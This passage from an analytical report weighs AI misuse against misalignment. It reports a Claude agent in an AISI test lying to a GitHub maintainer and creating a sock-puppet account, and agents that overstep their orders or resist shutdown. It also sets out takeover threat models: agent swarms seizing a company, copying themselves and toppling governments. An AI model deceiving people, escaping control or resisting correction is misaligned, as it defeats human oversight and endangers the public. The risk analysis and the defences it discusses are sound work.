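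Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's description of an AI takeover. AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He also said that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident", by which he meant what this report calls misalignment.

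He gave several reasons:

- **AI may improve very fast.** He thinks AI's growing skill at AI research could set off rapid recursive self-improvement. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if companies don't slow down.
- **Training rewards the wrong thing.** Models learn to earn high scores, which is different from learning to help people. In his statement on joining OpenAI's foundation board, he said researchers had long thought this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He considers the incidents of 2026 evidence that the danger is more than theoretical.
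- **Tests can mislead.** Models sometimes notice that they are in a test and adjust their behaviour, as he explained in a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.
- **Companies may be unable to stop.** If a company paused because its models had become dangerous, a rival country could steal the models or the methods and continue.

The second reason has the most direct evidence. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) describes one of Christiano's examples, which comes from AISI's test of hacking agents. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, and the project's maintainer was blocking it. The agent lied about what it had done and created a second account that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request. AISI says the attempts failed. Still, nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and deceiving people is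 one of the skills a takeover would need.

The first reason rests on a forecast. Christiano told Patel that recent results had changed his view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that these included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. That is rapid progress, but mathematics is unusually well suited to training because people can check a proof, whereas a system can't practise overthrowing a government thousands of times and see its score. But Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with.

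Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the takeover that Christiano considers possible. It begins like the attack on Hugging Face, with a swarm of agents inside an AI company, but this swarm gains effective control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies take control of the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. OpenAI's agents completed the first part on a small scale. The later steps need far greater abilities, and probably a more lasting aim than that of these agents, which lost interest in Hugging Face's systems.

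Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher than 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions. He thinks superintelligence has about a one in three chance of arriving in that case, so if a takeover needs superintelligence, *t* is above 30%. Someone who accepted his figures and put *m*₀ at 1% would have to put *m*₁ above 28% to consider misuse the more likely catastrophe. Few people have proposed a figure that high for a single year. His warning is therefore incompatible with ranking misuse first, unless his numbers are much too high.

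Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" for misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year. His figure doesn't quite contradict other estimates, since he included people who suffer collateral damage, but it does show how loose these estimates are. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

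Wilkins also asks why Christiano would sit on the board of an AI company if he believes this, instead of trying to shut it down. Christiano said he joined to reduce the risk, and his choice of job has no bearing on whether models learn to pursue high scores. His past views are more relevant, because he hasn't always been so alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

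### Likelihood and severity

Ranking misuse first can mean that it is the most likely cause of catastrophe or that it is the most serious danger, and one can be true without the other. Suppose there is a 3% chance that terrorists use AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and a 1% chance of an AI takeover that kills half of the world's 8 billion. The pandemic is three times as likely, but the takeover causes more expected deaths, 40 million compared with 3 million. Somebody who wanted to save the most lives would therefore worry more about the takeover.

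Counting deaths leaves out the effect on humanity's future. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, defines existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future and potential. Survivors of a pandemic could rebuild, but survivors of an AI takeover might not be able to. Christiano explained why in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. He imagined people gradually handing their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. If the handover went badly, people would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers could stop any attempt to replace them. In Toronto he added that a takeover would end humanity's ability to govern itself even if everyone lived.

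That argument supports ranking misalignment above an ordinary terrorist attack, even if the attack is considerably more likely. It gives less support for ranking misalignment above misuse as a whole, because some misuse could also do permanent harm. Revolutions have often succeeded when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and a dictator with an army of drones wouldn't depend on soldiers. Amodei describes AI-enabled tyranny as an attempt to take away people's freedom permanently. He also mentions mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could spread until they had destroyed all other life. He fears that a far more capable AI could help somebody make them.

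Ranking by severity puts disasters that people can't recover from above those they can, and both misuse and misalignment could cause either kind. Hacking and most terrorism move down the list, while AI-enabled coups move up. A case for ranking misuse first on severity should probably focus on dictators, but much of the research on misuse concerns criminals and terrorists.

It is hard to say whether permanent rule by a person would be better or worse than permanent rule by AI. A dictator needs a habitable planet, while an AI might need neither food nor air. A dictator might also care about other people, or have a successor who does. But an AI that had taken power for some unrelated purpose would have no reason to be cruel, and some dictators have been cruel for the sake of it. Technical evidence will not settle this question, and people's answers to it affect how they rank misuse and AI takeover.

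### When an agent goes beyond its orders

Some catastrophes could have both a malicious user and a misaligned AI behind them, which the comparison so far doesn't allow for. A criminal might tell an agent to break into one hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The agent finds that the hospital shares a supplier with 400 others, gets in through the supplier, and shuts them all down. The criminal wanted to do harm, but less than this, and the agent exceeded its orders, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either misuse or misalignment.

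A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The usurper has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to control it, since the point of using AI was to do without them. If the commenter is right, attempts at misuse increase the chance of an AI takeover, so *m*₁ and *t* are not independent.

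Christiano said that an AI trying to escape control could also recruit human allies or set groups with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or company abusing AI. That uncertainty could help the AI, because people are unlikely to agree on a response if they disagree about who is attacking them.

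How someone counts mixed cases can decide the ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% from malicious people whose AI does what they ask, 2% from misaligned AI with no malicious user, and 1.5% from malicious users and misaligned AI together. Misuse leads by 3.5% to 2% if the mixed cases count as misuse, and misalignment leads by the same margin if they count as misalignment.

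Comparing how much danger each remedy would remove is more useful than ranking the dangers. Stopping every malicious user would remove 3.5 points, from the pure misuse and mixed cases. Making every agent stay within its orders would also remove 3.5 points, as long as the harm users asked for would have fallen short of a catastrophe. With these figures the two remedies are equally valuable, so a ranking would not help anyone choose between them.

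### Defences against both

Defending against particular harms, as Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, makes the ranking even less important. For example, checks on orders for synthetic DNA would hinder both a terrorist and a misaligned AI trying to get a virus made, but many suppliers evidently do not check well. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Air purification and faster vaccines would also protect people, whoever released the virus.

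Security at AI companies is another shared defence. Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Better security would keep a foreign government from stealing a model and using it for conquest. It would also let a company pause a dangerous model without losing the lead to someone who had stolen it. Some of the same measures, such as restricting which systems can reach the internet, would make it harder for agents to escape.

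Other defences work against only misuse or only misalignment. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. The program accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. It does a lot to stop a malicious customer, but would do little against a misaligned agent that was working inside a company and planning something other than a biological attack. Making agents more obedient does nothing to stop a malicious user.

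A company with a fixed budget therefore still has to decide how much to spend on each. But if it has neglected the shared defences, it can start with those and postpone the argument.

### Where the policies conflict

A government can't postpone the argument over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, but the better policy depends on which misuse the government fears. Suppose one person in a million would use a dangerous model to attempt mass murder. If 10 million people download it, about ten will try. If only three companies have it, probably nobody will, but those companies and the governments that supervise them will have a power that everybody else lacks.

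Amodei explains in a footnote why he fears that small groups might cause destruction and large ones might seize power. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else combined, so the danger comes from whoever is already strongest. Destruction can be much easier than defence, so the danger comes from the large number of people who might attempt it. Restricting access to a model reduces the risk of destruction but can increase the risk that someone seizes power. Two people could therefore agree that misuse ranks first and still disagree about whether governments should allow open models.

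The risk of misalignment is another reason to restrict the release of models, since nobody can recall a misaligned model once people have downloaded it. It is also a reason, though a weaker one, to release models openly, because outside researchers can then examine them for hidden faults.

The responses to the two dangers conflict more sharply over how fast to develop AI. Amodei wrote in January that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted democracies to deny them advanced chips and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods immediately, until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks would take some months, possibly as long as a year. He admits that few people share this view.

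Their positions are closer than they look, because both want democracies to have a long enough lead to take time for safety work. Chip controls won't preserve such a lead if a rival can steal the finished model, although the rival would still need a lot of chips to run many copies of it. By September Amodei himself was calling for companies and governments to cooperate in pacing AI development. People still disagree about what to do if security stays poor and the rival is close behind. Somebody who mainly fears a foreign dictatorship with superintelligent AI would keep going, while somebody who thinks the AI itself is likely to take over would stop, since it would then matter little which country had built it.

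There is a similar conflict over how obedient AI should be. An AI that always obeys its owner would help him stage a coup. To prevent that, a company could train it to refuse seriously illegitimate orders, but then the AI has to judge which orders are legitimate, and a misaligned system could judge an order to shut down illegitimate. Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles and a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons. One compromise would be to let an AI refuse to take part in something but never resist being stopped or switched off. This would protect against both a usurper and a disobedient AI, provided that the usurper couldn't retrain the AI or replace it with one that never refused.
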